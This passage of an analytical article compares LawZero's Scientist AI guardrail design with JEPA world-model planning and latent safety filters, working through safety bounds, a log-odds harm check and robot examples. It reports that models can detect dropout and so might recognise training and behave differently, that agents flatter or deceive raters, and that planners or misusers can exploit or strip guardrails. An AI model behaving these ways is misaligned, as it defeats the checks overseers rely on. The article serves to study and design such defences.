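*d* is roughly the number of queries the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns of error become rarer as *d* grows. *N* is the number of patterns that would produce the harm, and the two *K* terms measure how much training and random initialisation happen to favour those patterns. Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to dominate because *d* is astronomically large. They note that Ψ can fall sharply if harmful errors lie along directions in which many networks have nearly the same loss. A single shared flaw that barely reduces accuracy could be such a direction.

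*R*_shell is also hard to measure. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't estimate the share of dangerous networks in the low-loss bands by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

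### Would training favour them?

In his talk, Bengio made the rarity argument using Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play has about a 10^−200 chance of following a winning strategy. Yet Go programs routinely find winning strategies, because training rewards them for winning. Rarity among random networks therefore offers protection only if training doesn't lead towards the rare networks, and *C*_bad measures whether it does.

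Consequence-invariant training is supposed to keep *C*_bad small. Since no reward depends on what the answers cause, training does not directly select for Predictors that cause harm. It could still favour them by accident if a property it does select for is correlated with danger.

One possible source of coordinated errors is an inner optimiser, an unintended goal-seeking process that arises inside a network. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't depend on where the errors come from. To cause serious harm, an inner optimiser would have to produce the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous Predictor, so *R*_shell and *C*_bad already include it. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long schemes harder. But one set of weights can give coordinated answers without memory, just as copies of a program behave alike without communicating.

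The reply includes inner optimisers in the bound but doesn't show that they are unlikely. The Predictor has to forecast the behaviour of people who plan, and a general planning procedure might be an efficient way to do this. If training tends to reach low losses through networks that contain such a procedure, and some of these networks use it for goals of their own, the dangerous share of the low-loss bands could grow far beyond its initial value, even without any reward for outcomes. The safety argument depends mainly on whether this happens, which the mathematics can't settle.

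Bengio and colleagues propose experiments that could give some evidence on whether training might favour the dangerous group of Predictors by accident. The experiments would compare Predictors with similar losses and check whether quantities that the training algorithm responds to, such as gradients, can be used to identify the ones that belong to a harmless stand-in for that group. If they can, training may be able to favour the dangerous group.

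A weaker result doesn't depend on the argument about *C*_bad. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. This result still requires that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to a large risk, and it doesn't cover any Predictor that a laboratory could train. Neither result covers honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between Predictors.

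### What LawZero has built and tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and gives no algorithm for contextualization. Someone still has to write software that sorts trillions of words into facts and communication acts with few errors. Attackers may try to plant false "facts" or influence the software.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the design loses no predictive power in principle. The probability of the next word in a text is the probability of the statement that the text continues with that word. A Predictor that matched its target could therefore recover what a language model predicts, using the same kind of network and similar amounts of data and computation. They haven't tested whether current training methods can achieve this.

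The full design's Predictor also doesn't start from a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero's near-term work, however, builds on existing models. The 2025 proposal plans to fine-tune a frontier model as a guardrail first, and *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero's immediate goal was a tool to attach to existing models. The organisation had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. A fine-tuned guardrail might work well, but the safety argument for the full design wouldn't automatically apply to it. Bengio and colleagues think experiments with fine-tuned models could at least show whether contextualized data and the new training objective make a model more accurate or safer.

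In published experiments, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence of a text. In some trials the researchers blanked out part of the activations, as dropout, a common training technique, does. In others they added random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from noise. A model that recognises dropout might be able to tell when it is in training and behave differently. The experiment supports LawZero's concern about today's models, but it doesn't test contextualization, the Explainer or consequence-invariant training.

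LawZero had not yet trained the core components at scale when it announced NVIDIA's donation in late July. Some of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose could begin with small models. One would give a Predictor pairs of otherwise identical queries, one asking whether X is true and the other whether someone said X, on topics where its training data consisted almost entirely of people's claims. If both answers followed what people usually say, contextualization would have failed at its main task.

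## Building an agent from the Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero intends to build agents too. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) suggested that non-agentic AI could be a first step towards safe agents. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 16 April 2026, Bengio said that an agentic Scientist AI is the next step after the guardrail. The scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that an action would achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, repeat the query for other actions, and use the answers to choose an action. This procedure would be a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

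Bengio admitted that earlier presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic part, while the world is demanding agents. A reader's comment under Wiblin's post about the interview gives an example from war, in which an AI that advises soldiers where to aim faces an AI that fires the gun itself. The adviser's owner then has a strong reason to let it fire too.

The 2025 proposal already explained how to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A programmer would feed the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query, so that it could keep track of what it had done. Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid this in non-agentic use, but called a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, a good starting point for stronger safety guarantees. Before building one, they would use the non-agentic version to study whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all, because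 an untrusted agent might hide back doors in the designs it proposed. They want such an agent partly to defend against a rogue AI, which could arise if hostile actors turned a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent.

In the April interview, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics, with a modified training method, would give an agent the same guarantees. In their July 2026 safety argument, however, Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds out of scope, and they list safety cases for agents as future work.

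### The guardrail rule

LawZero designed the guardrail for answers. Its designers first choose a harmful event *H*. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely *H* is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system abstains. It then compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

excess(*a*) = logit *Q*(*H* | *x*, do(*a*)) − logit *Q*(*H* | *x*, do(*a*₀)).

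Here *a* is the release, *a*₀ is abstaining, and *x* is the context. A negative excess counts as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold *α*, the scaffold withholds the answer.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction".

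Using log-odds makes the rule strict about rare harms. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. But the rule limits risk only relative to the risk of abstaining. With a threshold of 2, the odds of harm can rise about sevenfold, so the scaffold allows risks up to about 0.7% if abstaining carries a risk of 0.1%, and up to 45% if abstaining carries a risk of 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that situations in which abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. An agent will often be in such situations. For example, a car on a motorway can't abstain, so it needs a cautious default action, such as slowing down and pulling over.

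### Three ways to move a cup of tea

Suppose a household robot has one minute to put a cup of hot tea in the sink. The harmful event is that someone in the house gets scalded today. Action A is to carry the tea straight across a rug where a child is playing. Action B is to go around the rug, which may take too long. Action C is to ask a person in the next room to do it. The default is to leave the tea where it is.

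| Action | Probability of reaching the goal | Probability of harm | Excess log-odds | Passes a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: across the rug | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.96 | No |
| B: around the rug | 0.7 | 0.004 | 1.39 | Yes |
| C: ask someone | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0 | Yes |
| Default: leave the tea | – | 0.001 | 0 | – |

For A, the excess is ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −2.944 + 6.907 = 3.963. The scaffold rejects A and chooses B, which has the higher goal probability of the two remaining actions. It would choose C with a threshold of 1, and A if a programmer deleted the check. The Predictor's weights and answers are the same in all three cases.

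The safety check has to be a separate step. Bengio's example question is about the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the scaffold maximised this probability, and reaching the sink and scalding someone were independent, A would score 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and B would score 0.7 × 0.996 = 0.697, so the robot would choose A and cross the rug.

To choose between B and C, the scaffold only needs the Predictor to rank their goal probabilities correctly, but the harm check needs probabilities that are roughly accurate. If the Predictor gave A a harm probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the excess would be 1.61, so A would pass the check and the scaffold would choose it for its higher goal probability.

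Actions that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable risk. Action B raises the day's risk of a scald by 0.3 percentage points. If the robot runs twenty such errands and their risks are independent, the day's risk reaches about 6%, which is more than the risk from A alone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers have the same problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them, but leave the method to future work.

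### The same choice as JEPA planning

V-JEPA 2's planner looks for the movement *a* that solves

min over *a* of ‖*P*(*a*; *s*ₖ, *z*ₖ) − *z*_g‖₁,

where *P* is the predictor network, *s*ₖ and *z*ₖ describe the gripper and the current image, and *z*_g is the embedding of the goal photograph. Bengio's description and the guardrail rule together give

max over *a* of *Q*(*G* | *x*, do(*a*)), subject to excess(*a*) < *α*,

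where *G* is the statement that the robot has reached its goal.

| Part | JEPA planning | Scientist AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Embedding of a camera image, plus the gripper's state | Statements about the scene |
| Action | Seven numbers for a movement | A statement that the robot does something |
| Prediction | One future embedding | A probability for any statement |
| Goal | Embedding of a photograph | A statement |
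| Score | Distance to the goal, which the planner minimises | Probability of the goal, which the scaffold maximises |
| Harm | No term | A limit on the excess log-odds |
| Search | Cross-entropy method | Not specified |
| If no action is good enough | Moves anyway | Falls back on the default |

Maximising the probability of the goal is equivalent to minimising the cost −ln *Q*(*G* | *x*, do(*a*)), which is 0.11 for action A, 0.36 for B and 0.92 for C. Without the harm limit, the second problem is therefore an ordinary case of objective-driven AI, with a world model that works in language. Both systems can also act, observe the result and choose again.

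The designs differ in the harm limit, but that limit is part of the scaffold, and LeCun's design could include one too. If the planner instead used a weighted guardrail cost, minimising −ln *Q*(*G*) plus *w* times the harm probability, it would choose A when *w* is 5 and B when *w* is 6. The hard limit excludes A even if A's goal probability rises to 1.

V-JEPA 2-AC predicts one outcome and scores only the final picture, so it can't assign a 5% chance to a scald on the way. A Predictor could answer a question about the whole day, and its goal can be a sentence instead of a photograph. But the Predictor works with statements, so a robot would need another system to turn the camera image into a description of the rug and the child. Sentences are also poorly suited to specifying a hand movement to the nearest millimetre.

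The goal probability also helps with planning because it looks beyond the next action. The chance that the tea reaches the sink if the robot now steps left already includes a forecast of all the later steps. It therefore serves the same function as the critic in LeCun's design, a component V-JEPA 2 lacks.

### Where the actions come from

The example starts with three given actions, but a real agent has to generate its own. V-JEPA 2's planner evaluates 8,000 candidate movements before each step. Checking each one for both goal and harm would take 16,001 queries, including one for the default. At one second per query, this would take a single machine almost four and a half hours.

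The 2025 proposal has the same problem with scientific experiments because there are too many to list. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose experiments more often the more information they are likely to yield. To create training data, the system samples a candidate experiment, then a theory, and then the result the experiment would have if the theory were true. A second network learns from these samples to estimate how much information an experiment would yield, and its estimates are used to train the generator. In the interview, Bengio described an agent that chooses experiments this way, with information as the user's goal and avoiding harm as the safety goal. A generator for other kinds of action could work similarly.

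Good proposals make an agent more capable, but they also make the guardrail more likely to fail. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 dangerous actions that are very likely to achieve the goal, and the Predictor wrongly passes 1% of them. About ten will get through, and the scaffold will rank them above safer actions because of their high goal probabilities. If the errors are independent, the chance that none gets through is about 0.004%. The 2025 paper warns that simply asking a Scientist AI for plans could bring back some dangers of reward maximisation, even without a reward.

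Bengio accepts that a separately trained policy that learns to exploit an imperfect guardrail will find a way past it. One of his answers is to have the Predictor estimate how far to trust each of its probabilities. If A's estimated probability of harm is 0.005 but could be 0.08, the scaffold can use 0.08, which gives an excess of 4.46, and reject A. His other answer is to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network that answers two kinds of question, so that the developer can keep the policy from relying on actions the guardrail is uncertain about.

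Neither answer helps much when the network is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. One network may also make the same mistake in both roles. If it fails to detect the child, it will overrate the short route and underrate the danger. LawZero would need to test the combined system against a determined search for actions that it misjudges in both ways.

Like the safety bound for the Predictor, the guarantee that Bengio expects for agents covers only "challenging and harmful" goals, which a random network would almost never achieve. It doesn't cover ordinary accidents such as spilling tea on a child, which a clumsy robot can do without trying. Preventing those still depends on how accurate the Predictor is.

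### Goals in code and goals in weights

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) explains how current AI agents acquire goals that nobody specified. They pick up some by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, including the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. After training, the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Nobody can determine the model's goals by inspecting its weights.

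The Scientist AI agent's goal is written as a sentence and its risk limit as a number, so an auditor can read both and an operator can change them without retraining anything. Bengio and colleagues require explicit rules for choosing between self-consistent answers. These rules also apply to every other choice the scaffold makes, and someone has to audit them. Bengio considers even the guardrail slightly agentic because it decides whether to release something, but its only aim is to prevent harm, and anyone with access to the code can see this. He also wants society to set the risk threshold, because it expresses how much risk people will accept.

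This is a real advantage if the Predictor has no goals of its own. The scaffold is a few lines of code that call a huge network, and auditing those lines reveals little about what happens inside the network. A learned action generator weakens the advantage further, because training it to propose actions that achieve goals moves part of the goal-directed behaviour back into the weights. Bengio's version would learn without reinforcement learning, from records of what various agents did and what followed. He compares it to model-based reinforcement learning, which can also learn from all of an agent's past experience. The missing safety case for agents would have to show that such training keeps hidden goals out.

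An explicit goal can also be the wrong one. If *H* mentions only scalds, the scaffold may approve throwing the tea into the sink over somebody's laptop. Bengio and colleagues write that choosing a definition of harm that withstands optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think their definition needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But a scaffold that searches for the most effective action that passes the check does optimise against the definition. The Predictor can allow for several readings of an ambiguous definition and let a dangerous reading raise the estimated risk, but this doesn't add a harm that the designers forgot.

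On balance, explicit goals seem safer against accidental misalignment, because people can find and correct mistakes in the written goals. They help less against deliberate misuse, because someone can easily replace a one-line goal.

### Replacing the scaffold

In the interview, Wiblin mentioned the criticism that anyone could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking which action makes a goal most likely. Bengio agreed that LawZero's own agent would work roughly like this, with safeguards. A misuser can leave out the safeguards or write a harmful goal. Bengio gives the example of a person who wants AIs to replace humanity and removes the guardrail or tells the system to "fend for yourself". LawZero says the Predictor can judge whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle. It therefore has no reason to refuse, whereas a safety-trained language model has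 learned to refuse, and a misuser must get around that training.

The first defence is to restrict access, which Fornasiere and colleagues accept as necessary. If LawZero keeps the weights and the scaffold on its own computers, outsiders can't delete the harm check, and any loop they build around the answers is still subject to it. A careful misuser would split a harmful plan into harmless-looking questions. The guardrail can consider earlier queries, which helps unless the misuser spreads the questions over many accounts. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover such adversarial queries. None of these controls apply if somebody steals the weights.

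Restricting access to a model doesn't constrain whoever owns its weights, so Bengio wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. A treaty among countries would cover the removal of guardrails, but it would need inspectors who can tell which scaffold a government is running, and a government can change a scaffold much faster than it can train a model.

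The computation needed for search might also offer some protection, but a misuser might be able to avoid most of it. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Checking each one with two queries, one for the goal and one for harm, would take more than 6,000 years at a billion queries per second. A misuser could skip the harm checks, and if the Predictor's goal probabilities already account for later steps, the scaffold doesn't need to try every sequence. It can query the Predictor about the ten actions available at each step and take the best one, using 200 queries for the whole plan. That only works if the Predictor forecasts long plans well. Wiblin pointed out that earlier language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were poor at navigating a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to act usefully. A reader of his post likewise doubted that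 prediction alone could match agents trained with reinforcement learning.

In response to Wiblin, Bengio proposed training the system on records of agents' actions and their consequences. This would make LawZero's agent more useful, but also make a stolen Predictor more useful to someone with a different scaffold. As the agentic programme succeeds, the Predictor's poor practical skills therefore offer less protection against misuse. Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, which is more than LawZero can afford. A company, a government or large philanthropic donors would have to pay for it, and whoever ran the training would be the first to hold both the weights and the code that sets the goal.

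## World models used to check actions instead of choosing them

LawZero's agent would use a model built for answering questions to choose actions. Robotics researchers have done the reverse, using world models built for planning to veto actions. Other researchers have used V-JEPA's prediction error to identify videos of physically impossible events. Both uses are relevant to non-agentic AI, because a guardrail like LawZero's also has to predict harm without pursuing a task of its own.

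### Latent safety filters, step by step

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles by its closed end, the camera shows a failure only once sweets lie on the table. A useful filter has to step in earlier, while the arm can still keep them in the bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model to find the moment after which no movement can prevent the failure.

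The method starts with an action-conditioned model. For the Skittles experiment, this model used the design of DINO-WM, the 2024 planning system, and was trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. Images that showed a spill were then labelled, and a small classifier ℓ learned to give their embeddings a negative score and all others a positive one.

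The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To find the states that lead to them unavoidably, the filter needs a value function,

*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action *a*. *V* is the worst score that lies ahead if the robot does its best to avoid failure. Say a tipping bag scores 0.6, because nothing has fallen out yet, and a spill scores −1. If every movement from the tipping bag leads to a spill, its value is min(0.6, −1) = −1, so the filter treats the tipping bag as a failure too. If one movement would bring the bag back to a position with a value of 1, the tipping bag's value would be 0.6.

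An embedding in this system has about 98,000 numbers, too many for a table of values. A neural network therefore learns *V* by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model predicts, so this training doesn't require the robot to spill more sweets. Another network, the fallback policy, learns which movement keeps *V* highest. At run time, the filter predicts the result of each proposed movement. If *V* for that result is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the movement. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

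In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one sequence, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen, whereas *V* indicated the coming failure at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A rival filter that estimates the probability of failure allowed failures in 28% of trials. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22%, but the robot then left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

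For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy. They sealed the bags on the inside while recording the demonstrations, so the policy learned to lift them by the wrong end. On open bags, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. A well-trained policy did equally well with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter doesn't interfere much when it isn't needed.

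### What the filter adds to the world model

The filter needs recordings of failures, labels for them and a fallback policy. The fallback policy makes the filter partly an agent, because it moves the arm and favours futures without a spill. The filter is therefore goal-directed in the sense used here, although its goal is narrow. *V* is also a cost with its sign reversed, so a planner that always chose the movement with the lowest *V* would steer the arm towards spilling the sweets.

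A moving robot can't simply abstain as LawZero's guardrail can, but its fallback can be simpler than a trained network. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the fallback is a fixed formula for braking. The learned part then only judges whether an action is safe, meaning that nothing goes wrong if the robot brakes immediately afterwards.

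### When the predictions are wrong

Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter only on red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills from green and purple ones but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar while the predictor network had never learned how a stiff bag moves.

A safety filter can become overconfident when its world model mispredicts situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model of a simulated car, trained on data in which the car never enters a dangerous area. Given actions that would steer the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions will rate those actions as safe.

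Their remedy is to train several predictor networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The measure, *u*, leaves out the randomness that each network expects in the outcome, so it reflects missing knowledge and not mere chance. The failure score becomes

min{ℓ(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)},

with a positive constant *κ*. The score is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds *ε*, so the value function learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Seo and colleagues set *ε* with held-out recordings of familiar situations, so that few of them exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger.

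They tested the filters on 1,000 starting positions in a simulation, where a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Seo and colleagues | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with chance included in *u* | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

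The last row shows why the kind of uncertainty matters. A filter that counts ordinary randomness as danger prevents slightly more failures, but the robot often gets nothing done.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added to a car simulation a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement between the networks hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle despite the filter. Their own filter measures the error *e*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *ẑ*ₜ‖ between the last predicted embedding and the one the encoder produces from the camera image. It uses recent errors to calculate a radius that should cover about 80% of them, and enlarges the radius when too many errors fall outside it. It then judges the next action by the lowest *V* within that radius of the predicted embedding. With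 a threshold of 0.15, an action whose predicted value is 0.5 still fails the check if the lowest value within the radius is 0.1.

Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs with a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps old, theirs prevented about twice as many failures as the best of the others. But in simulation, it left more tasks unfinished when the world model no longer matched the robot's surroundings. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures under those conditions but often stalled the robot. Cao and Bansal's filter also reacts to errors only after they occur. It starts with a large radius for this reason, but it can still fail if there is a sudden change later on.

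### Surprise as a measurement

The distance between a prediction and what follows can be useful without any filter. Developmental psychologists show infants possible and impossible events and measure whether they look longer at the impossible ones. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test to V-JEPA. The model receives *C* frames of a video and predicts the embedding of the frames that follow. Its surprise at time *t* is

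*S*ₜ = ‖*P*(*E*(first *C* frames)) − *Ē*(later frames)‖₁,

where *P* is the predictor network, *E* the encoder and *Ē* its slowly averaged copy. The team moved this window along the video and averaged the results. Each test pair consists of two videos that match except for one event. In one video a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears, for example, and in the other it vanishes. V-JEPA passes if the impossible video has the higher average surprise, so guessing would score 50%.

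V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed objects. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video were close to chance. V-JEPA had no labels and no training on these tests, and a version trained on only 128 hours of different video still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. But Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property, so these are best-case figures. On colour changes, collisions and objects passing through each other, V-JEPA did not clearly beat untrained networks.

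Scores were lower on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark from the same laboratory with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on the main set, and people scored 96.4%. Bordes and colleagues think the model's low score is partly due to limited memory, since it processes only a few seconds of video at a time. RoboJEPA's higher figure for V-JEPA 2 may come from a different model size or test settings.

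Both tests mostly compare paired videos, whereas an alarm has to judge each video on its own. On single videos in IntPhys 2, the models performed near chance. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) shows that raw error can be misleading. In its simulation, a sphere falls towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the hole. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so on the platform the possible event produced a higher error than the impossible one. A single threshold for all videos gave 53.9% accuracy and flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible.

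Changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. Replacing a clip with one frozen frame tended to raise it, and shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered it. Hristov and colleagues found that recolouring raised LeWorldModel's error, although Maes and colleagues had found no significant effect.

A surprise score suits a non-agentic system because it needs no labelled failures or fallback policy and takes no actions. But it falls well short of a safety check, because it is available only after the event and most harm is physically ordinary. For example, a cup that falls off a table and breaks should cause little surprise. Surprise is better suited to showing that a model's predictions have become unreliable. Cao and Bansal use it this way, although a change in lighting might make their filter more or less cautious for no good reason.

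### What a checker needs that a planner does not

A filter can judge an action only by the information the encoder keeps. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a JEPA world model that LeCun helped develop. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in a random place. The block is visible to the camera, but the encoder can learn to predict its own next embedding without representing the block.

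One test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other. The planner's embeddings of the two scenes were almost identical, and a filter that used them classified the push the same way in both scenes of every pair. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped with only 10% of the pairs. A small separate encoder, trained only on the labels, got 86% right.

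To compare the three filters fairly, the team gave them the same target for missed hazards. Each filter gives every action a danger score and blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. The team set each filter's threshold at the 11th lowest score it gave to 598 hazardous actions kept out of training. A new hazard from the same source then has at most an 11 in 599 chance, or 1.8%, of getting through.

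| Embedding used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. But the guarantee is an average over all hazards, most of which involve walls, and the filter that used the planner's embedding missed 15% of the hazards due to the block. The methods for detecting a wrong model might not catch this problem, because if neither the predicted nor the observed embedding contains information about the block, the prediction error can stay small while the ball rolls towards it.

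This problem does not show up in the planner's success rate. The planner reached 72% of the goals that the block didn't cut off, both with the best filter and with no filter. But with no filter, 48% of all its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with 7% with the best filter.

A planner only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a checker needs accurate values near its threshold, including for rare hazards that barely affect an average. A planner can often correct a bad step with the next one, but in the example of the robot carrying tea, a single wrong approval can be enough to spill the bag.

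Calibration on past data may not be enough once a planner proposes the actions, because those actions may exploit the filter's errors. Mootz and colleagues' 2% target applies to random actions like those in their recordings, and they leave planner-chosen actions to future work.

Their best checker used none of the planner's trained weights. It learned from the same recordings as the planner, with labels for what had gone wrong, so only data carried over from planning to checking.

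## Which components are shared, and whether progress in one programme speeds up the other

The parts of LeCun's and Bengio's programmes differ in how easily they can move from one use to the other, as do the data and the encoder in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

| | V-JEPA 2 and its planner | Scientist AI Predictor and its scaffold | What could cross over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Internet video, then recordings of a robot arm | Statements, marked as facts or as things people said | Data, after conversion |
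| Representation | Grids of numbers | Statements that are true or false | Encoder weights, with a trained translator on top |
| Uncertainty | One predicted embedding | A probability for each statement | Ideas and some methods |
| Training signal | Distance from the encoder's own embedding of hidden or later frames | Distance from the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset | Individual techniques |
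| Actions | Seven numbers per movement | A statement that someone does something | Records of actions and their effects |
| Memory | The frames in the input, and nothing between calls | The context of the query, and nothing between calls | Scaffold code that stores observations |
| Choice of output | A search for the lowest cost | Rules for releasing or withholding an answer | Code and search methods, almost unchanged |

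The code that chooses outputs is the easiest part to transfer. Neither V-JEPA 2's search nor LawZero's release rule contains trained weights, so a programmer can copy either into the other system once a model produces the right kind of score.

Robot recordings may be more useful to LawZero than the networks others trained on them. The Scientist AI dataset would have few plain facts outside mathematics and science, and each Droid recording could add many, such as the gripper's position at one moment and a quarter of a second later. These facts would give the Predictor evidence about objects that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which would make it harder for the meaning of "the cup is intact" to drift towards "people would say the cup is intact".

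Internet video is harder to classify. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source partly to remove cartoons and clip art. V-JEPA 2 is trained on every clip as a sample of how the world looks, so a convincing special effect that gets through the filter teaches the model false physics. A contextualized dataset could keep both cartoons and special effects, with each clip labelled by channel and publication date. This idea from the non-agentic programme might improve a world model for planning, but Bengio and colleagues have not yet published an algorithm for contextualizing data, even for text.

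The encoder is an obvious candidate for reuse, but its numerical output would have to be converted into statements for the Predictor. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers that implement world models and found that only six offer a way to query the state of an object or a physical parameter while the model runs. To find out whether a cup is upright, a user would usually have to train another network to read this from the embedding. That network can make mistakes, so a carefully built dataset would record only that, for example, a captioning model reported an upright cup, and the Predictor would have to estimate how reliable the captioning model is.

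### Does V-JEPA 2's training meet Bengio's conditions?

V-JEPA 2 learns from a fixed collection of recordings and never receives a reward. The Predictor is similar in this respect, but Bengio and colleagues require it to meet several other conditions.

| Condition | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|
| No training signal from the effects of released outputs | Met in both stages, because the loss compares predictions with existing recordings |
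| Choice between versions based only on fixed data | Met as far as the paper describes it |
| New observations used only in a later training run | Met, because the weights stay the same on the robot |
| No memory between queries | Met |
| Zero loss only at the Bayesian posterior | Not met |
| Facts kept apart from people's claims | Not met |
| Correct answers about interventions | Not met in stage one, partly met in stage two |
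| Equal treatment of relabelled futures | Not directly applicable, because the definition needs statements and a prior over futures |

The conditions that V-JEPA 2 meets are fairly easy to satisfy, since an ordinary language model also meets them while learning to continue a fixed collection of text. Bengio and colleagues still worry about such a model because it learns to imitate people, including their drives.

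Planning research often breaks the condition that versions of a model must not be chosen by the effects of acting on its predictions. For example, Terver and colleagues chose their best combination by how well planners performed with it. If LawZero took an encoder from such a study, it would inherit a choice based on those effects. Assran and colleagues met the condition when they compared data mixtures and network sizes by average accuracy on six classification tasks, because these scores don't depend on anything the model caused.

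However, this kind of selection is weak. Suppose a laboratory trains *N* networks independently, each with probability *r* of being dangerous, and keeps one. The chance that at least one of them is dangerous is at most *N* × *r*, so the chance of keeping a dangerous one is also at most *N* × *r*, whatever rule the laboratory uses to choose. With 100 networks and a probability of one in a million, the limit is one in ten thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such low limit, because it can make millions of small adjustments towards higher reward.

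V-JEPA 2 clearly fails the condition on the training target, because a collapsed encoder would also bring its loss to zero.

Blocking the training signal is a technique that both programmes use. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the Predictor's loss into two parts:

*J*(*Q*) = *J*_past(*Q*_past; *D*ₙ) + *J*_future(*Q*_future; sg(*Q*_past)).

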